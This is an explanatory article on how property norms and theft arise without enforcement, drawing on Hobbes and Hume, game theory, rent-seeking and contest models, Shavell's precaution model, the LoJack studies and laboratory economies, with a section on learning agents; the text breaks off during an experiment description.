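# How norms of property and theft emerge among interacting learning agents

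## What do property, theft and private defence mean when nobody enforces the rules?

Property norms are shared expectations about who may use which resource. In most modern societies, police, courts and contracts support these norms. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have asked whether they can also arise among people, animals or computer programs that have no such institutions. A related question is whether agents who use their own effort or resources to guard their goods save the group from loss or use up more of what it produces.

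Two agents, A and B, live side by side and harvest ten units of grain each. At dusk either one can walk over and carry off the other's whole stock. The walk takes no effort, and there is no central enforcement, meaning no outside authority punishes or protects either agent.

Possession is physical control of a resource, whether or not anyone respects it, so A possesses the ten units of grain in its barn. If B carries the grain off without A's consent, that is taking (economists also say appropriation), and B now possesses the grain. Theft is taking that a rule or shared expectation forbids. A and B have neither, so B has not committed theft. If each instead left the other's barn alone, expected the same in return, and knew that the other expected it too, they would have a property norm, and taking grain from the other's barn would be theft.

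Bart Wilson, an economist who has also run laboratory economies with Kimbrough and Smith in which people can take from each other, argues in *The Meaning of Property in Things* (2018) that property, unlike possession, has to be taught. He points out that dogs, squirrels, scrub jays and small children defend what they hold without lessons. Only humans, he argues, teach their young how *not* to acquire things, so that a child passes over the nearer pair of mittens because it belongs to someone else. Biologists who speak of a squirrel's property in its tree would object to this use of the word, but the distinction is useful because an agent's defence of its own grain does not show whether it respects anyone else's.

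Private defence is anything a holder does, using its own effort or resources, to keep its holdings from being taken. Examples include fences, passwords and the scrub jay's habit of hiding its food again when a rival has watched. Collective protection covers everyone's holdings, and the group jointly supplies the effort and resources. If there is a third neighbour, C, A's new fence may lead B to take from C's barn instead. This shift in taking from defended holders to undefended ones is called displacement.

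All this assumes that the resource is rivalrous, meaning that one agent's use of it prevents others from using it. Grain and processor time are rivalrous, but copied data is not, because the original holder still has the file.

### Two claims about life without a sovereign

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), thought that A and B could not reach a property norm by themselves. He argued that people are close enough in strength and wit that anyone who plants or builds must expect others to join forces and dispossess him. Knowing this, each does best to strike first. Even those who would be content with little must do the same, because anyone who holds back alone becomes prey to the rest. The result is what Hobbes called a state of war, a standing readiness to fight even when no battle is under way. In that state there is no "mine and thine", and each person has only what he can get, for as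 long as he can keep it. People also produce little worth taking, because nobody works hard for a harvest he may lose.

As evidence, Hobbes pointed to people who lock their doors and chests even where laws protect them, to what happens in civil wars, and to peoples in America who he believed had no government beyond small families. In *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, he concluded that property begins only once some power can make people lose more than they gain by breaking an agreement.

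One passage there, however, gives a reason to keep agreements that doesn't depend on a sovereign. A "Foole" asks why anyone should keep an agreement when breaking it benefits them. Hobbes answers that nobody survives alone, and that others will accept a known cheat as an ally only by mistake, so a cheat risks losing future partners. He limits this answer to agreements that one side has already carried out or that some power can compel.

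The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), started from similar premises and reached a different conclusion. He argued that people quarrel over possessions because these are scarce and can be taken undamaged, and because people care mostly for themselves and their own circle. Nobody can take the satisfactions of another person's mind, and an attacker who injures someone's body gains none of its advantages. Hume's remedy was a convention to leave each person in possession of what he has. People need not promise to follow it, since they restrain themselves once they see that doing so serves their own interests better. Two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke because each sees that his own effort is useless without the other's. Hume thought the rule of stable possession develops in the same way,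 slowly, through "repeated experience of the inconveniences of transgressing it".

In *Of the source of allegiance*, Hume held that people in small societies with few goods can keep possession stable without government, since there is little to covet in a neighbour's hut or bow. He cited the American peoples as proof that people without government live in concord. But when riches grow, he argued, present temptation outweighs the distant interest in order, and people have to invent magistrates.

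Both men say that there is no property before there is a rule, so taking things in that condition wrongs nobody, and both expect large, rich societies to need a government. They disagree about whether convention or government comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) treats as fundamental the objection that Hobbesian theory explains government by a contract, yet contracts and promises themselves rest on convention and so could not arise in a pure state of nature.

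Evidence could help resolve the rest of the disagreement between Hobbes and Hume. If Hobbes is right, restraint in a group without an enforcer should not last, output should stay low, and adding someone with the power to punish should increase both restraint and output. If Hume is right, members of a small group with modest wealth should take less from each other as they gain experience, even without an enforcer, and take more again as the group or its wealth grows. The American example doesn't settle the disagreement, because each author interpreted second-hand reports to suit his case. Experiments and simulations can provide better evidence because a researcher can change the group's size, the stakes and the presence of a punisher one at a time.

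### The taking game

Collective welfare, unless a study defines it otherwise, is the sum of all agents' payoffs, including those of the takers. A raid in the opening case doesn't change that sum. B ends with twenty units and A with none, so the total is still twenty. If both raid, they swap the contents of their barns and each still has ten. A pure transfer can therefore be ruinous for the victim, and grossly unfair, without making the group poorer.

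The loss comes from effort. Suppose a raid takes up part of the working day, so that an agent that raids harvests seven units instead of ten. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B leaves A's grain | B takes A's grain |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves B's grain** | 10, 10 | 0, 17 |
| **A takes B's grain** | 17, 0 | 7, 7 |

If B stays at home, A gets 17 by raiding and 10 by staying put. If B raids, A gets 7 by raiding and nothing otherwise. Raiding is better by seven units whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. So both raid and end with 7, although both could have had 10 by staying at home. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual raiding is its only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing course alone. Hume likewise noticed that a man may impoverish himself by one honest act, yet everyone gains when all keep to the rule.

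The total drops from 20 to 17 with one raider and to 14 with two. Each raider reduces the total by the three units of grain it did not grow, however much it steals. Guarding also reduces the total. If each agent spends two units on a fence that keeps the other at home, each has 8 and the pair has 16. That is less than 20 but more than 14, so whether the fences made the pair poorer depends on what the two would have done without them. An agent that expects to be robbed may also plant less, a loss that is easy to overlook because it involves no raiding or guarding.

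Repeated meetings can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose each meeting is followed by another with probability *p*, and each agent leaves the other's grain alone until the other takes from it, then always takes from then on. An agent that takes first gains seven units today (17 instead of 10) and loses three at every later meeting (7 instead of 10). The expected number of later meetings is *p*/(1 − *p*). An agent therefore does at least as well by showing restraint when 3*p*/(1 − *p*) is at least 7, which means that *p* must be at least 0.7.

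Peace is easier to keep when raiding is more wasteful. If a raid wastes six units of harvest instead of three, the chance of meeting again needed to keep the peace falls to 0.4. If it wastes nothing, no chance is high enough, because mutual taking is then no worse than mutual restraint, so the threat of it deters nobody.

Repetition makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Two agents that always raid are also in equilibrium, whatever the value of *p*, since neither gains by stopping alone. The peaceful rule also requires that the agents can recognise each other and notice what is missing, and that they know of no last meeting. If both know which meeting is the last, they have no reason to hold back in it, so they have none in the one before, and so on back to the first.

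### Conventions and norms

A convention is a stable pattern that each agent prefers to follow as long as the others do, even though another pattern could have worked. Driving on the right is the usual example. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis developed this account of conventions as solutions to coordination problems, and it is arguably still the standard view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

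Mutual restraint can be a convention in the repeated game but not in the single meeting, where A prefers to raid even when it is certain that B will not. The details of ownership are more plainly conventional. Hobbes listed several workable rules for things that people can neither divide nor share: take turns, draw lots, or let the first possessor keep them. In the hawk-dove game, a model of contests over a single prize, respect for the possessor is similarly one workable rule among several. Actual rules differ from place to place. Wilson (2022), in *The primacy of property; or, the subordination of property rights*, contrasts the English hunter, who may call a deer killed in an open field his own, with Cephu, a Mbuti hunter in central Africa who could not claim the antelope he had speared because he had set his net ahead of everyone else's.

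A norm can hold where self-interest alone would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains that following a convention is in each person's immediate interest once others follow it, whereas complying with a social norm almost never is. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people comply because they believe that enough others conform and that enough others think one ought to. For a person who prefers to conform when both beliefs hold, the payoffs change. Suppose that robbing a neighbour who has left one's own grain alone now feels as bad as losing eight units. The 17 in the table becomes 9, which is less than the 10 from restraint. Robbing a raider doesn't feel bad in this way, so raiding back remains the better reply. The dilemma has become a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and which one the pair reaches depends on their expectations.

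### Two kinds of learning agent

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, which in the grain example could be the stock it holds each night. It typically starts by acting more or less at random, with no idea of theft. After each batch of experience, an algorithm adjusts the agent's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that turn an observation into a choice, so that actions which brought more reward become more likely. Learning here means this change in weights, which usually takes many thousands of rounds. If raids on A's barn keep ending badly, B's weights shift towards staying away, and B stays away even if A has stopped guarding, until further training changes the weights again. When several such agents train together, each adapts to neighbours that are also changing.

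A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text, chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a command line or the moves of a simulated village. The model's weights usually stay fixed while the agent deals with other agents, so the agent learns mostly through changes in the text given to the model. This text consists of the context, which holds the instructions and recent events, and the memory, which holds notes that the program saves and retrieves later. If A robbed B last week, B can act on that only while some record of it remains. The model has also been trained on a great deal of human writing about ownership and punishment, and has often had further training in acceptable conduct. If an agent refrains from stealing on its first day, this therefore does not show that its group developed a norm.

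### How to tell a norm from deterrence

If B never touches A's grain, B may fear the fence or A's revenge, or may already have plenty. Hume observed that nobody treats air and water, which are plentiful, as property. A reinforcement-learning agent may never have learned how to raid. B's behaviour alone does not show which explanation is right. A norm can also exist when people rarely do what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect them to share. They rarely shared, but they went to this trouble because a sharing norm still influenced them.

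One informative test is to remove whatever protects the grain. If grain is scarce, B knows how to take it, nobody is watching and retaliation is impossible, but B still leaves it alone, its restraint is hard to explain by deterrence. People often comply with norms even when they are completely anonymous. Habit could also explain B's restraint, particularly if its weights formed while the grain was protected.

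Disapproval is another sign, but its strength as evidence depends on who disapproves. Wilson treats resentment as the feeling that moves a holder to act when someone else treats his thing as theirs. But a victim's anger is weak evidence, since a dog will growl over its bone. An objection from a bystander who has lost nothing is stronger evidence, and Hume thought that injustice displeases us even when it is too distant to affect our interests. The bystander may also impose a sanction, a penalty that one agent inflicts on another for what it did. Sanctions are hard to identify in the bare taking game, because a raid is the only hostile move and so serves as both offence and punishment. To observe disapproval, a researcher has to give the agents a separate way to express it, such as speech, a fine or exclusion from trade.

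Suppose a stranger, C, then arrives with no history with A or B, no allies and no reputation for hitting back. If A and B spare each other but take everything C has, the peace between them may be only a truce between two agents that can hurt each other. If they leave C's grain alone from the first evening, they are respecting possession itself, whoever the possessor is. Sparing C is therefore good evidence of a property norm, but robbing C does not prove that A and B have no such norm between themselves, because many human norms apply only within a group.

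## Why could private defence leave a group worse off?

Whether the fences in the grain example made the pair poorer depended on how much effort raiding would have wasted without them. When a thief can choose among several victims, the effect of a lock on the group also depends on where he goes after encountering it.

### Theft as wasted effort

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967, reprinted in 2008) that people spend real time and materials to win transfers and to stop others from winning them. Several earlier studies had found that monopolies and tariffs, which economists normally deplore, cost society very little. Those studies treated the money that a monopolist gains from its customers as a transfer, which leaves society's total wealth unchanged. Economists now call such spending to win transfers rent seeking, and theft is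 perhaps its plainest case.

Econlib, an online library of economics, has a version of the argument in which dishwashers consider becoming thieves. As more of them do, theft becomes less profitable because the easiest targets are gone and victims have bought locks, alarms and guard dogs. Dishwashers stop switching when the next one would do about as well by keeping his job. The last thief's time and effort are therefore worth about as much as what he steals, so no equal gain offsets his victim's loss.

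This holds only for a thief who was nearly indifferent about stealing. A skilled burglar who would have worked for much less keeps the difference, so thieves as a group usually waste less effort than the value of what they take. The victims' spending on locks adds to that waste.

### A contest over the harvest

Bush and Mayer (1974) and later economists dropped the separate roles of thief and victim. In their models, everyone chooses between producing and fighting over the product. According to *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of this work by Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), Trygve Haavelmo had modelled the same choice in 1954, with no discernible effect on other economists. Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led the revival of the subject decades later.

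A small contest shows how the models work. A and B have one unit of effort each. A puts *a* into conflict and B puts *b*, where conflict covers both grabbing and guarding. Whatever they have left produces output one for one, so joint output is 2 − *a* − *b*. They share it in proportion to their conflict effort, and A's payoff is

*a*/(*a* + *b*) × (2 − *a* − *b*) = 2*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

If neither fights, each gets one unit. But A could then put 0.01 into conflict and claim all the remaining output of 1.99, so peace is not an equilibrium. A does best where a little more conflict effort no longer changes its payoff, which is where 2*b*/(*a* + *b*)² = 1. B faces the same problem, so in equilibrium both choose the same amount *f*. Substituting *f* for *a* and *b* gives 2*f*/(4*f*²) = 1, so *f* = 1/2.

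Each agent then produces half a unit, so joint output is one unit instead of two. Each receives half a unit, and neither has a larger share than it would have had in peace. Yet either agent would be worse off if it disarmed alone. If B keeps devoting half a unit to fighting and A cuts back to a quarter, A's payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.42.

Private defence leaves a smaller share of resources for production as the number of contestants grows. *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights* (Bruner and Boyce, 2013) models *N* agents who each put a fraction (*N* − 1)/*N* of their resources into conflict. With four agents, that is three quarters, leaving a quarter for production. The agents can also consume their endowment directly, safe from theft, so this result holds only if each unit invested in production yields more than *N* units.

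The loss of exactly half comes from the rule for dividing the output, which economists call a contest success function. A common variant raises each agent's effort to a power *m*, which measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. The same calculation then gives *f* = *m*/(1 + *m*). If *m* is 1/2, an agent that fights four times as hard as its rival gets only twice the share, and each puts a third of its effort into conflict. If *m* is 2, each puts in two thirds. Hirshleifer argued in 1995 that anarchy can last only where extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns and incomes stay above what people need to survive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions when they wrote their survey, so the models are better evidence for the direction of the loss than for its size.

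Under another rule, the agents might not fight at all. Suppose A's share is 1/(1 + e^(*k*(*b* − *a*))), so that it depends on the difference between the two efforts, and an unarmed agent still keeps something. When neither agent is armed, a little conflict effort raises A's share at a rate of *k*/4. Since joint output is two, A gains *k*/2 per unit of effort. But each unit of effort also reduces joint output by one unit, half of which would have gone to A. If *k* is 1 or less, A gains nothing by arming, and peace is an equilibrium even when the agents meet only once. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, likewise found that a single meeting without property rights need not lead to conflict.

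Skaperdas also found that an agent's power tends to be inversely related to its resources, valued by what they can produce. Suppose A in the first contest produces two units of output per unit of effort while B still produces one. A now gives up more output than B for each unit of effort it spends fighting, so A puts about 0.44 into conflict and B about 0.62. Joint output is 1.5 instead of the 3 they could produce without fighting, and B, the less productive agent, takes 59 percent of it.

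### Weapons and walls

In these contests, the same effort is used both to seize property and to defend it, as a rifle can be. A wall can't be used to seize anything, so Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, modelled offensive weapons and fortifications separately. They were interested in whether a "nonaggressive equilibrium" could exist, in which nobody spends anything on weapons and every claim to property is fully secure.

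Whether owners can reach such an outcome, and how much they must spend on walls to do so, depends on how well walls work against weapons. Suppose A has a harvest of one unit and spends *h* on walls. B sees the walls and then decides how much, *g*, to spend on weapons. If one unit of wall offsets *r* units of weapons, A keeps the fraction *rh*/(*rh* + *g*) and B takes the rest. The first small amount B spends on weapons returns 1/(*rh*) per unit spent. Once *h* reaches 1/*r*, this return is at most one unit, so B does not attack.

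When walls have a three-to-one advantage, A spends a third of the harvest on them, which deters B completely. A keeps the other two thirds, and B doesn't fight and gets nothing. When walls and weapons are equally effective, complete deterrence would use up the whole harvest, so A does best to spend a quarter and accept losing some of the harvest to B. B also spends a quarter. They split the harvest evenly, but each has only a quarter left because half the harvest went into walls and weapons.

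If A builds no walls, B can take everything with almost no effort, and collective welfare stays close to one. This is the highest collective welfare of the three cases, although A has nothing left and little reason to plant again. Grossman and Kim call the relation between economic welfare and the security of property complex, and this small example supports their view.

*Predation and Accumulation* presents a related model of two dynasties over generations, in which predation can destroy wealth as well as move it. When the would-be predators are poor relative to their prey, the prey tolerate some predation because deterring it isn't worthwhile. Over the generations, the prey's property then becomes less secure and they build up productive capital more slowly.

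### Ten owners and one thief

So far a defence has affected only the agent it keeps out. When there are several possible victims, one owner's defence also affects the others. For example, ten owners might face one thief, who takes ten units from a randomly chosen owner without a lock. A lock costs 1.2 units and always works.

If nobody has a lock, each owner expects to lose one unit. Paying 1.2 for a lock to avoid an expected loss of 1 is not worthwhile, so nobody buying a lock is an equilibrium. Suppose a few owners buy locks anyway, perhaps because they are nervous or own something precious. The thief still takes ten units, but from the smaller group of owners without locks.

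| Owners already locked | Expected loss of each unlocked owner | Is a lock at 1.2 worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | No |
| 1 | 1.11 | No |
| 2 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.00 | Yes |
| 9 | 10.00 | Yes |

The first lock saves its buyer an expected loss of one unit but adds one ninth of a unit to the expected loss of each of the nine other owners, so the group's total expected loss stays the same. Each new lock gives the remaining owners a stronger reason to buy one. Once two owners have locked, the other eight each face an expected loss of 10/8 = 1.25 units, and they buy locks too. This displacement of theft onto owners without locks continues until the last owner locks, which leaves the thief with nothing to take.

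The ten owners have then spent 12 units to stop a transfer of 10, so they are two units worse off even counting only their own losses. Collective welfare, which includes the thief's payoff, has fallen by the full 12, because stealing takes no effort in this example. No owner wants to remove his lock, because he would become the only easy target and lose ten units. The same ten people can therefore settle into either outcome, depending on whether two of them become afraid.

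De Meza and Gould studied choices of this kind in *The Social Efficiency of Private Decisions to Enforce Property Rights* (draft 1986, published 1992). In their setting, an owner who closes his land to outsiders may send them to land that is still open. Owners weigh the cost of enforcement against their own gain and ignore the effect on everyone else, so they may enforce their rights too much or too little.

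Changing how much effort theft takes can reverse the result. Suppose each theft takes effort worth nine units, so the thief barely profits. Without locks, the group now loses nine units to wasted effort. If locks cost 0.8 each, every owner buys one without waiting for the neighbours, they spend eight units in total, and the thief switches to other work. The group is then one unit better off, though at the old price of 1.2 it would still be three units worse off.

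Defence can also bring a net gain by making production worthwhile. Suppose growing ten units of grain takes work worth six, and a raider steals half of any unguarded crop. A farmer who would keep only five units does not plant. With a lock worth one unit, he plants, keeps all ten and gains three units after subtracting the work and the lock. Nobody else loses anything, because there was no crop to steal before.

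### What owners leave out of the calculation

In *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, Steven Shavell (1991) worked out which of these effects an owner takes into account. His model has many identical households, many thieves, and no public law enforcement. Thieves put in effort until the cost of breaking into one more house equals the value of what they would take from it.

A precaution against theft can have three benefits, which Shavell calls theft reduction, diversion and deterrence. Theft reduction means that a thief gets away with less once he is inside. Diversion means that he goes to another house instead. Deterrence means that thieves steal less because everybody takes more precautions and theft is less profitable everywhere. Which benefits count depends on who decides on the precaution and whether thieves can see it from outside.

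| Who decides | Theft reduction | Diversion | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, hidden precaution | Counts | Does not occur | Ignored |
| One owner, visible precaution | Counts | Counts | Ignored |
| All owners together | Counts | Does not occur | Counts |
| Society, including thieves | Does not count | Does not occur | Counts |

A single owner ignores deterrence because one more safe in one house barely affects how much thieves work. Owners acting together cannot divert theft to each other, since they all have the same window bars. For society as a whole, less theft does not count as a gain, because it only means a smaller transfer.

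Let *s*(*x*) be the amount a thief takes from a house with precautions *x*, and *p*(*x*) the chance of a break-in when every house has precautions *x*. Both fall as *x* rises. An owner with hidden precautions adds to them until the last unit spent reduces the expected haul by one unit, which happens when −*p*(*x*)*s*′(*x*) = 1. Owners acting together also count the falling chance of a break-in, so they stop when −*p*′(*x*)*s*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)*s*′(*x*) = 1. The social optimum is at −*p*′(*x*)*s*(*x*) = 1.

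The value of the stolen goods, *s*(*x*), appears in the social condition, even though the transfer itself is supposed not to matter, because it reflects the effort thieves put into stealing. In Shavell's example, a precaution cuts the chance of theft by 10 percent, and a thief would have taken $1,000. The owners save $100 on average. A thief who keeps stealing until another theft would gain him nothing puts about $1,000 worth of effort into his last theft, so society also saves $100, in thieves' effort.

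In the model, owners take more precautions when thieves can see them than when they cannot. When precautions are hidden, owners acting alone take fewer than they would choose together. Owners acting together take more than is socially optimal, because they also spend money to reduce the transfer from owners to thieves. But an owner acting alone may take more or fewer than is socially optimal, whether or not the precautions are visible, so the model does not show that private defence is wasteful in general.

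Owners are more likely to protect their property excessively when thieves can see the protection. Shavell notes that as thieves become able to compare houses without error, the diversion effect grows without limit, because an owner needs only slightly better protection than the neighbours to escape theft altogether. Owners also have a reason to advertise hidden defences, for example with a sticker about a car alarm, even if this only sends the thief to the next car.

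The model leaves out some harms of theft, including damage to stolen goods and owners working less because they fear theft. Shavell expected leaving out the reduced work to matter little for his comparison, because owners bear that loss themselves and so have reason to consider it when they buy locks.

### One car tracker, hidden and visible

LoJack is a small radio transmitter that installers hide in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. A thief cannot tell whether a parked car has one, so researchers can use LoJack to test how hidden defence affects people who haven't bought it.

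Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply in central cities where LoJack, a hidden tracking device, became available, and fell less in the rest of the state. They estimated that an additional unit in a high-crime area produced social benefits of up to 15 times its cost. Buyers received less than a tenth of the total benefit, so they had far too little incentive to buy, as Shavell's model predicts for hidden precautions. Rates of other crimes barely changed, so the thieves do not seem to have switched to burglary.

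*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the study, reports that every three units installed in central cities prevented one theft per year. The police recovered 95 percent of stolen cars that had the device, compared with roughly 60 percent of all stolen cars, and arrests were three times as likely. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops, which dismantle stolen cars for parts.

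*Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study, puts the share of cars with the device at about 2 percent five years after LoJack entered an area. According to the slides, so small a share could still produce an effect of this size because one tracked car can lead the police to a whole chop shop. If 3 percent of cars have a tracker, a chop shop that takes in 50 cars a year has a 78 percent chance of receiving at least one, and a shop that takes in 100 has a 95 percent chance.

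Car theft fell by 50 percent in Boston and 35 percent in Newark after LoJack arrived, but these citywide figures call for more caution because crime was changing quickly in those years for other reasons. Ayres and Levitt's own estimates are better evidence because they drew on 57 large cities from 1981 to 1994, including places without LoJack, and on data about policing, local economies and the age of the population.

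*Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) studies an exclusive agreement in Mexico under which Ford fitted LoJack to every new car of certain models in certain states. After a trial in one state, the system went into four states from 2002. Ford dealers there advertised which models carried it, so thieves could avoid protected cars by looking at the model.

Thefts of the equipped models fell by about 55 percent. Most of the prevented thefts were displaced to unequipped cars in neighbouring states, where the increase was especially strong for models that came with LoJack across the border. Thefts did not change significantly in distant states or among other cars within the LoJack states, so the thieves, or the chop shops that paid them, seem to have looked for the same models elsewhere more than for different models nearby.

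Only 40 percent of the equipped cars still had the recovery service at three years old, yet theft of these cars stayed about as low as when all of them had it. Within a protected model, owners who had let the service lapse still benefited because thieves could not tell their cars from the rest. The contrast between the two countries fits Shavell's distinction closely, although they differ in much besides advertising, including their police. The pattern inside Mexico is also hard to explain without displacement.

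### When theory predicts harm

The case against private defence is strongest when thieves can see who has it and can easily reach another victim. The lack of any clear effect in distant Mexican states suggests that distance limits displacement, and a thief who cannot easily go elsewhere may give up. Even a visible defence can be worth having on balance. *Alarming Behavior*, a dissertation on burglar alarms, found that alarms measurably diverted burglars to homes without them, but judged the overall social effect likely to be positive.

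Harm is also likely when a defence keeps out trading partners along with thieves. Suppose a wall costs one unit and saves its owner an expected loss of three, but also prevents an exchange worth one unit to the owner and three to a neighbour. The owner gains one unit by building it. The pair loses five: the cost of the wall and the four units from the exchange, while the taking it prevents was only a transfer. (Shutting others out can have a benefit of its own where they would overuse a shared stock, such as a fishery.)

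Insecurity can make trade unattractive. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe countries that may prefer to forgo foreign trade because protecting it costs too much. They add that opening trade in a contested resource can lead the rivals to arm more heavily, at a cost greater than the gains from trade. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1995), in *Competing for Claims to Property*, include the loss of tradeability, uncertainty and open conflict among the costs of insecure property.

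Tools that can be used for both attack and defence bring back the contest in which half the output disappears. An agent that arms only to protect its own harvest gives its neighbour a reason to arm too. Such tools also crowd out purely protective ones. In Bruner and Boyce's model, agents can contribute to collective protection, which makes everyone's output more secure. If they choose all their spending at the same time, nobody contributes, because a unit spent on conflict both protects an agent's own output and captures some of the others'.

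The outcome changes if agents must commit resources to collective protection before they decide how much to fight. Two agents then each put a third of their endowment into protection and two thirds into production, up from half without commitment, and neither fights. With four agents, commitment helps less. Each puts a fifth into protection, two fifths into conflict and two fifths into production, compared with a quarter into production when they cannot commit. These are predictions about self-interested agents who calculate correctly. *Security of Property as a Public Good* (Campos-Ortiz, Putterman and colleagues, 2012) is one of the studies in which people faced similar choices in the laboratory.

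## What happened to groups of people who were given private defences?

The models of locks, walls and contests assume that agents work out their best move. Experimental economists have put real people in similar situations. They build a small economy on networked computers, pay participants cash for what they earn in it, and include no rule in the software against taking from others. In some versions, participants can also protect what they hold.

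### An economy where taking is free

Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, studied groups with no means of protection and groups whose members could choose to protect themselves. Wilson (2015), in *Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property*, describes the experiment's economy. Eight people each control a field and a house on a shared screen. For the first ten seconds of a period, each field produces red and blue items in whatever mix its controller chooses. Everyone can then drag items around until the period ends 90 seconds later, when each person earns cash for the items in their own house. A session lasts 67 minutes, and participants can chat throughout, but they may not make threats or arrange payments outside the laboratory. In every seventh period the fields produce nothing, but people can still talk.

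The experimenters explain how to drag items to one's own house. They do not mention that participants can also drag items into or out of other people's houses, so participants have to discover giving and taking for themselves.

They also have to discover the benefits of specialising. Half of them become more productive the more they concentrate on red, and the other half the more they concentrate on blue. Working alone, a person who is better at red can earn 30 cents a period, and one who is better at blue can earn 26. If the two specialise and trade at the competitive price, they can earn 90 and 80 cents respectively. Their combined earnings rise from 56 cents to $1.70, so about two thirds of the possible earnings depend on trade.

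Taking happens after production has finished and requires only a drag of the mouse, so the taker gives up nothing. A raid here is therefore close to a pure transfer, and a group becomes poor mainly by failing to specialise and trade. Someone who makes only red items has to rely on somebody else for blue ones, and meanwhile holds a large pile of red items that anyone can take.

Kimbrough and colleagues found that property emerged in some groups without outside enforcement. Members of these groups organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded each other that everyone would benefit from not stealing, and showed through their actions that they meant to cooperate. Private protections, however, tended to make outcomes worse on average. Some protected groups may still have done well, and protection may have benefited the people who used it, as a lock helps an owner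 whose neighbours have already locked their doors.

People in such an economy may earn little because others take from them or because they have not discovered exchange. In an earlier experiment by Crockett, Smith and Wilson, the software made taking impossible. Wilson reports that roughly half the pairs still never discovered exchange, whereas groups of four always did, and early. Kimbrough and colleagues started people in pairs, then merged them without warning into groups of four and finally into one group of eight. Some of the low earnings in the early periods therefore probably came from pairs who had not yet realised that they could trade.

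### How protection could make a group poorer

Because this economy depends so heavily on trade, a barrier that also keeps out trading partners is especially costly. If the red specialist could shut everyone else out completely for free, the specialist would earn a secure 30 cents a period. Trading in the open would earn the specialist 90 cents minus whatever others took. Shutting everyone out therefore pays only if others would take more than two thirds of the 90 cents.

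A red specialist who expects to lose 70 percent gains three cents by withdrawing (30 instead of 27). The blue specialist, who had no say in the decision, can fall from 80 cents to 26. This resembles the problem with visible locks, where the buyer ignores the effect on the neighbours. If everyone withdraws, nobody takes anything, and the group earns a third of what it could have.

Barriers can also rule out solutions that people might otherwise invent. *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2011) studied people in a similar economy with costless theft. In five of the six sessions, they developed a convention of "mutual taking", through which exchange crowded out theft.

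All eight people in these sessions were together from the start, which made stable possession harder. Wilson reports that every group discussed letting anyone take from a field but nobody take from a house, a rule that nobody proposed in the related experiments. People could put what they wanted to share in the field and keep the rest at home. A lock on every field would have prevented this form of trade. Kimbrough had tried to predict the participants' behaviour with simulated agents, but failed because the people invented a convention that the simulation did not include. Once he made that convention available to the agents, they adopted it and again behaved like the people.

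A third possibility is that protection makes an agreement harder to sustain, because agents lose less when it breaks down. In the repeated grain game, the threat of endless mutual raiding keeps the peace if the chance of meeting again is at least 0.7. Suppose the two agents instead respond to a betrayal by retreating behind their fences, which leaves each with eight units at every later meeting rather than seven. The betrayer then loses two units at each later meeting instead of three. Peace now requires 2*p*/(1 − *p*) to be at least 7, so *p*, the chance of meeting again, has to be at least 0.78.

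People may also take a defence as a sign of distrust. Kimbrough and colleagues stress that members of successful groups showed their commitment through their actions. Someone who spends on protection shows doubt about the others' intentions, or may be preparing to take from them without fear of retaliation.

A difference in average outcomes between protected and unprotected groups fits all four explanations, so it does not show which is right. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change one feature of the protection at a time. If a lock stops others from taking goods but lets the owner give them away, isolation cannot explain any harm. A lock that nobody else can see cannot signal distrust. If groups still do worse with free, hidden locks that allow trade, the most likely remaining explanation is that people with a safe fallback make less effort to agree.

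### Weapons and shields without trade

Another way to set isolation aside is to study an economy with nothing to exchange. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009) gave six students at George Mason University a total of 144 units. Each student started with between 19 and 29, depending on their rank in a short quiz meant to make them feel entitled to their holdings. Each unit left in earnings paid $0.00077 per second. Participants could convert units into offence, to take from others, or into defence, but converted units paid nothing. The researchers did not tell participants that the session would last 40 minutes. Someone who started with the average 24 units, kept them all in earnings and lost none would have made $44.35.

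An attacker with *o* units of offence succeeds against a target with *d* units of defence with probability *o*/(*o* + *d*). A successful attack normally takes one unit, and the attacker then has to wait 20 seconds before using the weapons again. A single unit of offence always succeeds against someone with no defence, and could bring in about 15 units in five minutes if the victims did nothing.

Defence reduces this danger but is expensive. Nine units of defence cut the chance of success for one unit of offence to one in ten, and they cost a person with 24 units more than a third of their income. The attack may still be worthwhile, because an attacker who strikes every 20 seconds gains one unit every 200 seconds on average, and each stolen unit earns money until the end of the session. Ignoring the short conversion time and any retaliation, the stolen units make up for the income lost on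 the weapon if more than 400 seconds remain. To make one unit of offence unprofitable from the first second, a target would need 59 units of defence, about twice the largest starting endowment, so nobody could buy complete deterrence alone.

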